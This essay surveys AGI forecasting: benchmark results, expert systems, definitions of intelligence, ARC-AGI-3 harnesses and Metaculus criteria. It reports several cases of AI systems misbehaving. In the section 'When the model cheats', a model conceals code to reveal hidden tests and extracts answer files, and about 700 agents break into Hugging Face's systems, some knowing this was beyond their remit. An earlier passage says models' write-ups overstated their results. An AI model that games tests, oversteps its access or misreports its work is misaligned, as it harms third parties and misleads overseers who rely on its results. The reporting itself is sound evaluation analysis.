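Researchers have to decide what to work on, and agents at OpenAI do little of this. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced in the September data. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment in interviews, and said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But the researchers also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

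In November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both results can hold if a design can be competent without being worth running. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

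Todd describes a benchmark called LMCA for scoring philosophical arguments, the other task on which METR's models fell short. Redwood Research built it from over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models each score the arguments, and the benchmark measures how well the scores agree. Models have improved steadily for three years, and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. But a model could become good at scoring existing arguments well before it could think of good new ones, which is harder to test.

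Todd also cites a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, on which GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Progress has been faster since about the start of 2026 on a test of research taste, in which models design experiments that use as little computing power as possible. These gains count against the view that AI improves only at mathematics and programming. But benchmarks can only cover skills that somebody has found a way to score, so a list of them will tend to leave out the skills that are hardest to check.

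### Whole projects

Epoch AI tested whether AI can do a research project from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. The researchers' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

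The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report, and the models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better but still achieved less than the human method, even though they already knew of it.

The comparison sets a high bar because the researchers chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget probably wouldn't match it either, so achieving 15% of the gain doesn't mean a model has 15% of a researcher's ability. The overstated write-ups are a more practical problem, because an employer who can't trust an agent's account of its results has to pay someone to check them, and checking research can take nearly as long as doing it.

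Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher took from his own job. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. They met about two-thirds of the grading criteria, but an employer may have little use for a research plan that lacks the other third. In November Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for an employee.

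The largest gain on real projects has come on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It consists of projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would find the AI's at least as good. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

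The index rose by about 0.27 log-odds a month over that year, compared with 0.15 for the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI. So progress on paid work isn't always slower than the rate in OpenAI's data. But freelance projects resemble benchmark tasks in that the client supplies a written brief and the necessary files. Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather much of the context itself, and Fable 5.2 still fell short of an employee on them.

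## Would a collection of narrow expert skills count as general intelligence?

Leading models do some work as well as specialists and other work worse than an ordinary employee. Perhaps they are collections of separate skills, each of which developers trained for its own sake, so a forecaster can infer little from success at one kind of work about the rest. AI researchers have argued about this since the 1970s, when they built programs that matched specialists in one subject and were useless in every other.

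### MYCIN and XCON

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules to make expert decisions in one domain. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built the expert system MYCIN at Stanford University in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria causing severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It had about 500 rules. Under one of them, if bacteria are in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that they are *Bacteroides*.

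MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion. To find out whether the bacteria were *Bacteroides*, it collected every rule that ended in that conclusion and checked each rule's conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a rough measure of the strength of evidence. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors $x$ and $y$, MYCIN combined them as $x + y(1-x)$, so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

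In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments that MYCIN and several doctors had recommended. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

XCON was a commercial success. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers could combine thousands of parts into a computer. XCON worked forwards from a customer's order, adding missing cables and assigning each part a place until the design was complete. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year.

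Neither program could handle anything its rules left out. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic, and nothing else, for a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before the two weeks were up, because MYCIN had no rules about replacing fluids. It also had no concept of death or of time passing.

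Stanford researchers later took out MYCIN's medical rules and used the rest of the program for lung tests and structural engineering. The method of applying rules was general, but experts had to supply new rules for every new subject. Rules also went out of date. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 of them, and Digital's staff changed about half of them every year as the company's products changed.

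### What the comparison with today's models claims

People who compare today's models with expert systems argue that a high score in one domain shows skill in that domain only, because the system is skilled only where its developers put in work. Such a system could pass a hundred professional exams and still fail one that its developers had not prepared it for.

A language model differs from a collection of expert systems in two ways. It learns medicine, law and programming in a single course of training, without anyone writing rules for it, and it can combine them. A user can ask it to explain a blood test in simple Portuguese, then to write a program that plots the results. Fifty separate expert systems would form 1,225 pairs of subjects, and somebody would have to write rules for every pair that a user might want to combine.

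A weaker version of the comparison holds. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper about a benchmark of unfamiliar games, argues that today's reasoning models can automate a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and a program can check their answers. Companies pay for data and checking programs in domains where they expect a profit, as Digital paid for rules about its own computers. Models that beat experts at some tasks but fail at others people find easy are usually called "jagged". On this view, the word is misleading because models do well wherever somebody has trained them well.

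The steady gains on philosophical arguments, which no program can check, are evidence against this view. But high scores alone don't rule it out, because developers choose what to train on and rarely disclose it.

### The case that breadth is enough

If a system does nearly every task that people value, it may not matter how it came to do so. Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI companies to produce a growing collection of services, each good at a bounded kind of task, and argued that the collection could have general ability even if no single service did.

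The collection avoids the problem of expert systems because one of its services develops new services. Suppose a shipping company needs software that reads customs forms from a country no existing service covers. A development service collects examples, trains a new model, tests it and adds it to the collection. The collection now has a new skill, although the model that reads the forms will never learn anything else. Drexler also objects to definitions of intelligence that confuse competence with the ability to learn, since one part of a collection can learn while another does the work.

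Economic definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, are also about what gets done. Sarma and colleagues write that their definition emphasises measurable task performance over whether a system pursues goals by itself. A bundle of narrow programs could count as AGI under a definition like this, but not under the Metaculus questions, which require one unified system.

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further, arguing in a comment in *Nature* that general intelligence had already arrived. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

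- the Turing-test tier, which includes adequate conversation and basic literacy;
- the expert tier, which includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields;
- the superhuman tier, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think language models have reached the first two tiers and that almost no person reaches the last. They don't require a machine to master every cognitive task, because no person has. A pocket calculator fails their test because it has depth without breadth, and MYCIN would fail for the same reason.

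In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a collection of philosophers' replies, Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough look-up table could hold a good answer to every possible message, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. For messages of 1,000 characters from a 30-character keyboard, the table would need about $10^{1477}$ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build it. He means the example to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, so it is reasonable to ask how a system produces them.

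That is a fair point about the meaning of "intelligence", but it doesn't help a forecaster much. If the table could be built, it would do people's desk jobs, and Ana's milestone would have been reached.

Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply knowledge from one domain to another and form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent. Conner considers this reply too hasty. The disagreement matters in practice because most jobs require employees to act without waiting for a question.

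### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, set out the main alternative in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

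$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the information the system had about the task at the start, and experience is the practice it received. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that practice.

Suppose two systems start with knowledge worth 80 hands of a new card game and reach the same standard, one after 20 more hands and the other after two million. If the score is skill divided by prior knowledge plus practice, the denominators are 100 and 2,000,080. The faster learner therefore scores about 20,000 times higher, even though a spectator couldn't tell the two apart. MYCIN scores badly because nearly all of its skill came from priors that its programmers wrote.

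Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is as good at chess as one who needed a single year. This is true if chess is all anyone wants, but learning speed matters when the work changes. If a fixed collection of skills covers 95% of the tasks in a job, and new tasks replace a tenth of the job's tasks each year, the collection covers only 69% after three years. So even someone who cares only about economic output has to care about learning if the output is to last, as Digital discovered with XCON.

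A related objection is that language models can't keep learning on the job. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed after release, so anything it picks up later has to fit in its input or in files it can read. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student written notes about the mistakes. The notes can record which keys to press, but they don't give the next student a feel for the instrument.

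Chollet's definition is often confused with the objection about learning on the job. *PotARCin* (2026), a paper about one of Chollet's benchmarks, points out that skill acquisition in Chollet's sense means working out a rule from the few examples in a task, not learning continually over months. Like a person with severe amnesia who is still excellent at puzzles, a system could be very good at working out such rules and yet unable to learn over time.

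### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's benchmarks are meant to measure skill acquisition directly. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a handful of possible actions, but isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

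The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for that level is $(h/a)^2$, with a cap for unusually fast solutions. An AI that takes 40 actions where the human took 20 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the opening level is worth a fifteenth of the total.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. A player would get roughly that score by efficiently finishing only the first level of one of the 13 games. Models that had won olympiad medals could not work out simple games that members of the public solved the first time they saw them. The result was awkward for Chen and colleagues, who had announced human-level intelligence the month before.

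The comparison with people was a little unfair, though. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps hidden except when it tests models. The standard and adapted setups are two versions of the software around the model.

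| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not tested |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not tested |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower standard score of 79% for Fable 5.2 in November.

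ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. Within six months, AI was learning these games faster than people by the foundation's measure.

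Counting actions leaves out how much money a run costs. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. More importantly for Chollet's definition, the count includes only experience within the game and leaves out the huge amount of text and practice in the model's training.

### Does the adapted setup show generality or fitting?

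A harness is the software around a model. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The adapted harness preserves that reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the adapted setup is how people use its models, since ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex have both settings switched on. The settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to a sixth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both scores.

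A good way to judge whether a setup is general or fitted to the games is to check whether it contains information about them. Keeping a record of the model's own thoughts builds in no such information, and would help as much with other tasks, such as preparing a tax return. People also remember their recent thoughts while playing the games. The adapted score therefore seems the better measure of how well the model can learn a new game, while the standard score also tests how well it takes notes.

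ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this reading. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned before each move. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The model's main difficulty seems to have been retaining what it had worked out, because if the difficulty had been working out the rules, more reasoning should have helped on both setups.

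Some other setups are fitted to the games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so the researchers' strategy helped only on games it happened to suit. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 99% without changing any model's weights. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. This strategy is much more general, but the score covers only the public games. When a game went poorly, they also reran it with a second model and kept the better score.

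Fitting can also happen during training, and neither of ARC Prize's setups would reveal it. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation thinks this happened with the two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote that colour 3 was green and colour 6 magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code.

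Faisal reports even clearer evidence that narrow training can substantially raise scores on ARC-AGI-2. A model with only 76 million parameters, very few by current standards, scored 35.7% after training from scratch. In March 2025 that score would have looked like strong evidence of general reasoning, but such a small model presumably can't do much else. Once developers can train systems for a benchmark meant to measure how well they learn, the scores reflect what the systems have already learned.

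ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to train for, because its designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Nobody outside the companies knows how many game-like puzzles GPT-6 Astra was trained on, so its score is strong evidence of learning within this family of games and weaker evidence about learning in general.

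The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% result. ARC Prize does not make that claim, because the games are small and predictable and each has a fixed goal. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended work in the real world.

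The games do provide some evidence on learning without changes to the weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files as they played. They scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card, with no training of the weights on the test games. Notes are therefore enough for learning a game that takes a person about 20 minutes. Patel's objection is about skills that take months, and ARC-AGI-3 has nothing that long.

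### How uneven can a general intelligence be?

Critics also cite jaggedness as proof that today's models lack generality. Chen and colleagues can answer that people's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless at algebra, and we still consider the surgeon generally intelligent.

People's abilities tend to be correlated, so an employer who learns that an applicant won a mathematics olympiad can safely assume that the applicant can keep a calendar. That inference is much riskier with AI. Hong found that even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. People can also fill a gap in their skills by practising, whereas a gap in a model's skills may last until its developer releases the next model.

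*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, accounts for uneven skills by rating performance and breadth separately.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
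| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

To get a general rating at a given level, a system has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thus accept part of each side's view, since they judge a system by what it can do but count learning as one of the things it must do. MYCIN would rate as competent or better in the narrow column but would not qualify for the general one. The scheme's weakness is that it requires success on "most" tasks without an agreed list of them, so two people can place the same model at different levels.

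*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has such a list. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide that into ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Each is worth 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
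- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on their measure of general intelligence. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories, the ability that learning on the job depends on most. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and searchable files as workarounds for missing memory, not as memory. On this view, Frieder's agents, which learned a game by keeping files, would still lack the ability to store long-term memories.

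### Two systems with the same average

Two AI systems could both average 81 across the ten abilities, where 100 is the level of a well-educated adult. One could score 90 on nine abilities and zero on storing long-term memories, while the other scores 81 on all ten.

| Rule | Forgetful system | Even system | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten scores | 81 | 81 | Tie |
| Lowest of the ten scores | 0 | 81 | Even |
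| At least 80 on every ability | Fails | Passes | Even |
| At least 85 on most abilities | Passes, with nine | Fails, with none | Forgetful |

The last two rules are both thresholds, but they rank the two systems in opposite orders. Someone who defines AGI as "human-level on most things" could therefore disagree with someone who defines it as "human-level on everything" about which system is closer to AGI.

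The right rule depends on the work. The forgetful system could translate contracts, because a translator can start each one afresh. It would do poorly as a social worker, because a social worker has to remember for a year what twelve families have said and what has already been tried. For that job, 90 on the other abilities can't make up for the zero, and an employer who saw only the mean wouldn't know about the zero. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly point out that a system could have a total of 90% and still suffer from something like amnesia.

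The lowest score is also a flawed measure because it depends on a single test. Suppose each test has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. The even system's true score is 81 on every test, but the lowest of its ten measured scores would be about 73 on average. It would score at least 80 on all ten less than once in 200 attempts. A rule that requires every score to reach a threshold needs either very accurate tests or a threshold well below the level people want.

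The choice also changes forecasts. A mean rises smoothly as a model improves at anything, so it is easy to extrapolate. If the forgetful system improved to 100 on its nine good abilities, the mean would reach 90, and a forecaster might put AGI a year or two away. But the lowest score would still be zero, and the forecaster couldn't tell from the trend when it might rise.

### Which disagreements are about words?

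Maudlin could agree with Chen and colleagues about every answer a model will ever give and still disagree with them about whether it is intelligent. No experiment on the model's output would settle that disagreement, and it would not change any forecast date. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, criticizes the comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because many people use AGI to mean AI that can take over most jobs. A reader can accept that a model is as generally intelligent as a typical person and still doubt that it could do an accountant's work next year.

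Whether Drexler's collection of services counts as one system is also mostly a matter of definition, though it matters for forecasts whose rules require a unified system. The factual question is whether the collection can develop new services without people, and so far there is little evidence that it can. In Epoch AI's experiment on inventing a training method, models fell far short of the human method.

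The two views of skill acquisition predict different results in new domains. If models have a general ability to learn, they should do well at a kind of task that nobody trained them for, whereas if they are collections of trained skills, they should do badly until developers start training them on it. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A low score at launch would be weak evidence for either view, because benchmark designers pick tasks that current models fail, which makes a low score almost certain. It would be more informative to choose the tasks without trying them on AI first, or to record how much training on similar tasks developers need before scores rise.

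An employer could test the claim that models must learn on the job by giving an agent a job for a year, letting it keep whatever notes it likes, and hiring a person for the same job on the same day. Patel's argument implies that the person will make far fewer mistakes in the twelfth month than in the first, while the agent will improve for a few weeks and then level off. If notes are a good enough substitute for learning, both should keep improving. Ben set a higher threshold than Ana because of this concern about learning on the job, so an agent that kept improving all year would give Ben grounds to lower it.

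## What would be a sufficient test of "AGI by a given year"?

A test is sufficient for AGI if no system that falls short of AGI could pass it. No benchmark has met that standard so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the new model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he leaves users to decide whether this model meets the definition. Information Age reports that other AI experts questioned the claim. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

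### Why a high score is seldom enough

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is an AGI, and that an AGI would pass a certain exam 95% of the time. How far a pass should change her mind depends on $f$, the chance that a model which falls short of AGI would pass too:

$$P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9f}$$

If $f$ is 50%, a pass raises Clara's estimate from 10% to only 17%. If $f$ is 1%, a pass raises it to 91%. The exam is a sufficient condition only if $f$ is zero. A fail can be more informative than a pass, because it lowers her estimate from 10% to about 1% when $f$ is 50%. Benchmarks therefore tend to work better as necessary conditions than as sufficient ones.

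It is easy to underestimate $f$ before any model has passed a hard exam. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Progress was even faster on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of about fifty research-level problems on which the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in spring 2026. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen").

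One explanation for such a rise is that developers train on the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems that OpenAI has (25%) and 11 of the 20 it doesn't (55%). Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. But testing on hidden problems can't show whether a developer has trained its model on thousands of similar ones, which is legitimate but still makes the score a poor guide to other kinds of work.

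Any benchmark is also a non-random sample, since its designers need tasks that they can grade. FrontierMath problems have answers that mathematicians already know. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead used 68 questions associated with Paul Erdős that were still unsolved as of August 2026. Each model had $300 per problem and no human help, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 98% on FrontierMath, solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. The low score also depends on the test conditions, since AI has settled much more famous problems with more money or more guidance.

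Solving famous problems isn't a good test either. Adamczewski and Bloom list the weaknesses of this test, most of which they take from the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows whether ten solved problems came from twelve attempts or two thousand. They often leave out the cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, and how much of the solution was already in print. Different models also rarely attempt the same problems.

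### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a number. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

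METR normally marks such attempts as failures. The table shows how much that choice changes the horizon, and when the horizon would reach Ana's 2,000 hours if it then doubled every 3.6 months.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | September 2028 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | December 2027 |
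| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | May 2027 or earlier |

No way of counting the cheating attempts is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Leaving the attempts out removes most of the evidence about the longest tasks, because METR had no honest attempts left for several of them. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

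METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. It based this partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess a model's risks, but a forecast can't use Sol's horizon as new evidence for the trend if the trend helped to determine that horizon.

Cheating can extend beyond the test itself. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability in which agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some recognised that attacking the scorer in this way was outside their remit but joined in anyway. A model can score on an impossible task only by cheating.

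A test of whether AI can replace employees should count cheating as failure, because an employer who finds that an accountant has forged a reconciliation doesn't give credit for the balanced books.

### An audit of the Metaculus conditions

Metaculus' two questions combine four very different conditions to reduce $f$. Both questions remained open after several of these conditions had probably become easy for leading models.

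| Question | Condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Loebner-style Turing test | Apparently never properly run |
| Weakly general | 90% on Winograd schemas | Almost certainly met |
| Weakly general | SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in training | Score met, training limit probably not |
| Weakly general | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play | No known run under these rules |
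| General | Two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio | Apparently never properly run |
| General | Build a model car | Not met |
| General | 75% on every MMLU subject, 90% on average | Probably met |
| General | 90% on interview-level APPS problems, first answer only | Probably met, but developers seldom report it |

The Winograd schemas show how a system can pass a test without having the ability it was designed to detect. The designers chose sentences that a program was not supposed to be able to resolve from statistics about text. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated, at least on the existing sentences.

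The SAT condition has become harder to meet as models have improved. A commenter on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* guessed that every current language model has SAT questions in its training data, and that no company would remove them just to satisfy a forecasting question. If so, GPT-6 Astra could get a perfect score and still not qualify. The Atari condition is similarly ambiguous, because a model that has read walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge* isn't learning the game from the screen alone. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that leading models may be able to explore all 24 rooms, but nobody seems to have published such a run.

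*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the Turing test the hardest of the four weaker conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who notices that a system never makes typing errors can ask about that next, whereas an exam can't adapt. In response to this kind of worry, commenters on Manifold said that ChatGPT had already passed some versions of the test. But the difficulty depends heavily on the judges, so passing an informal version doesn't show that a system would pass with judges who know its habits.

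Assembling the model car is the only condition that is clearly out of reach for now. Benaich thinks robotics is only approaching the stage that language models reached with GPT-2 in 2019. In a test by the robotics company Skild, a robot that watched videos of unfamiliar tasks scored 66% on the company's measure of how many steps it completed. That is far too low for assembling a detailed kit, because the chance of finishing a task falls with each added step.

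One system has to meet all four conditions, so the probability of AGI by a given year can't be higher than the probability of the least likely condition, and it is usually lower. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2028, the chance of all four is 80% if they are always met together, but 41% if they are independent.

Even an easy test can delay the answer if nobody runs it. Suppose AI could pass the Loebner-style test today, but each year there is only a 20% chance that someone organises one to the required standard. The median wait would be just over three years, for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Manifold's copy of the harder question can avoid this delay because it accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers that a system can meet the four conditions. Brockman's remark about the AGI era doesn't say that, so it doesn't qualify, and OpenAI has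 little to gain from making such a specific claim about the model car condition.

A late ruling doesn't change the recorded date, but it can still decide a bet. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, to be settled by a Metaculus question. If a bet used the harder question, someone could correctly predict that AI would be able to do every desk job and still lose, because the question also requires a robot to build a Ferrari.

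### Could a narrow system pass the harder question?

The opposite complaint is that even the harder question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* showed a 76% chance that it is, though few people had traded. The market's creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself might meet all the conditions. Their rough standard is whether, given enough computing power and resources, anything fundamental would stop the system from running a company, developing new medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war.

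A developer could train a single network on exam questions, programming problems, conversation and thousands of model kits. It would be one system, as the question requires, and it could explain an exam answer and describe its progress on the model car. It might still be useless at planning a conference, because having one set of weights doesn't broaden a system's skills.

The question can be too hard for some AGIs and still too easy for lesser systems trained to pass it. Suppose an AGI would meet each of the four conditions 90% of the time and a lesser system would meet each 50% of the time. If the conditions are independent, an AGI passes all four 66% of the time and a lesser system 6% of the time. Passing all four raises Clara's estimate to 54%, compared with 17% for passing one, but a third of AGIs fail. Once developers train for all four conditions together, the conditions are no longer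 independent for a lesser system, and much of the gain disappears.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

People who disagree about AGI sometimes try to agree on conditions by betting. In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, bet against a claim that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen:

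- a score above 80% on every task in MMLU;
- a training run of more than $10^{30}$ operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent;
- over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, first answer only;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed;
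- Tesla cars that make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

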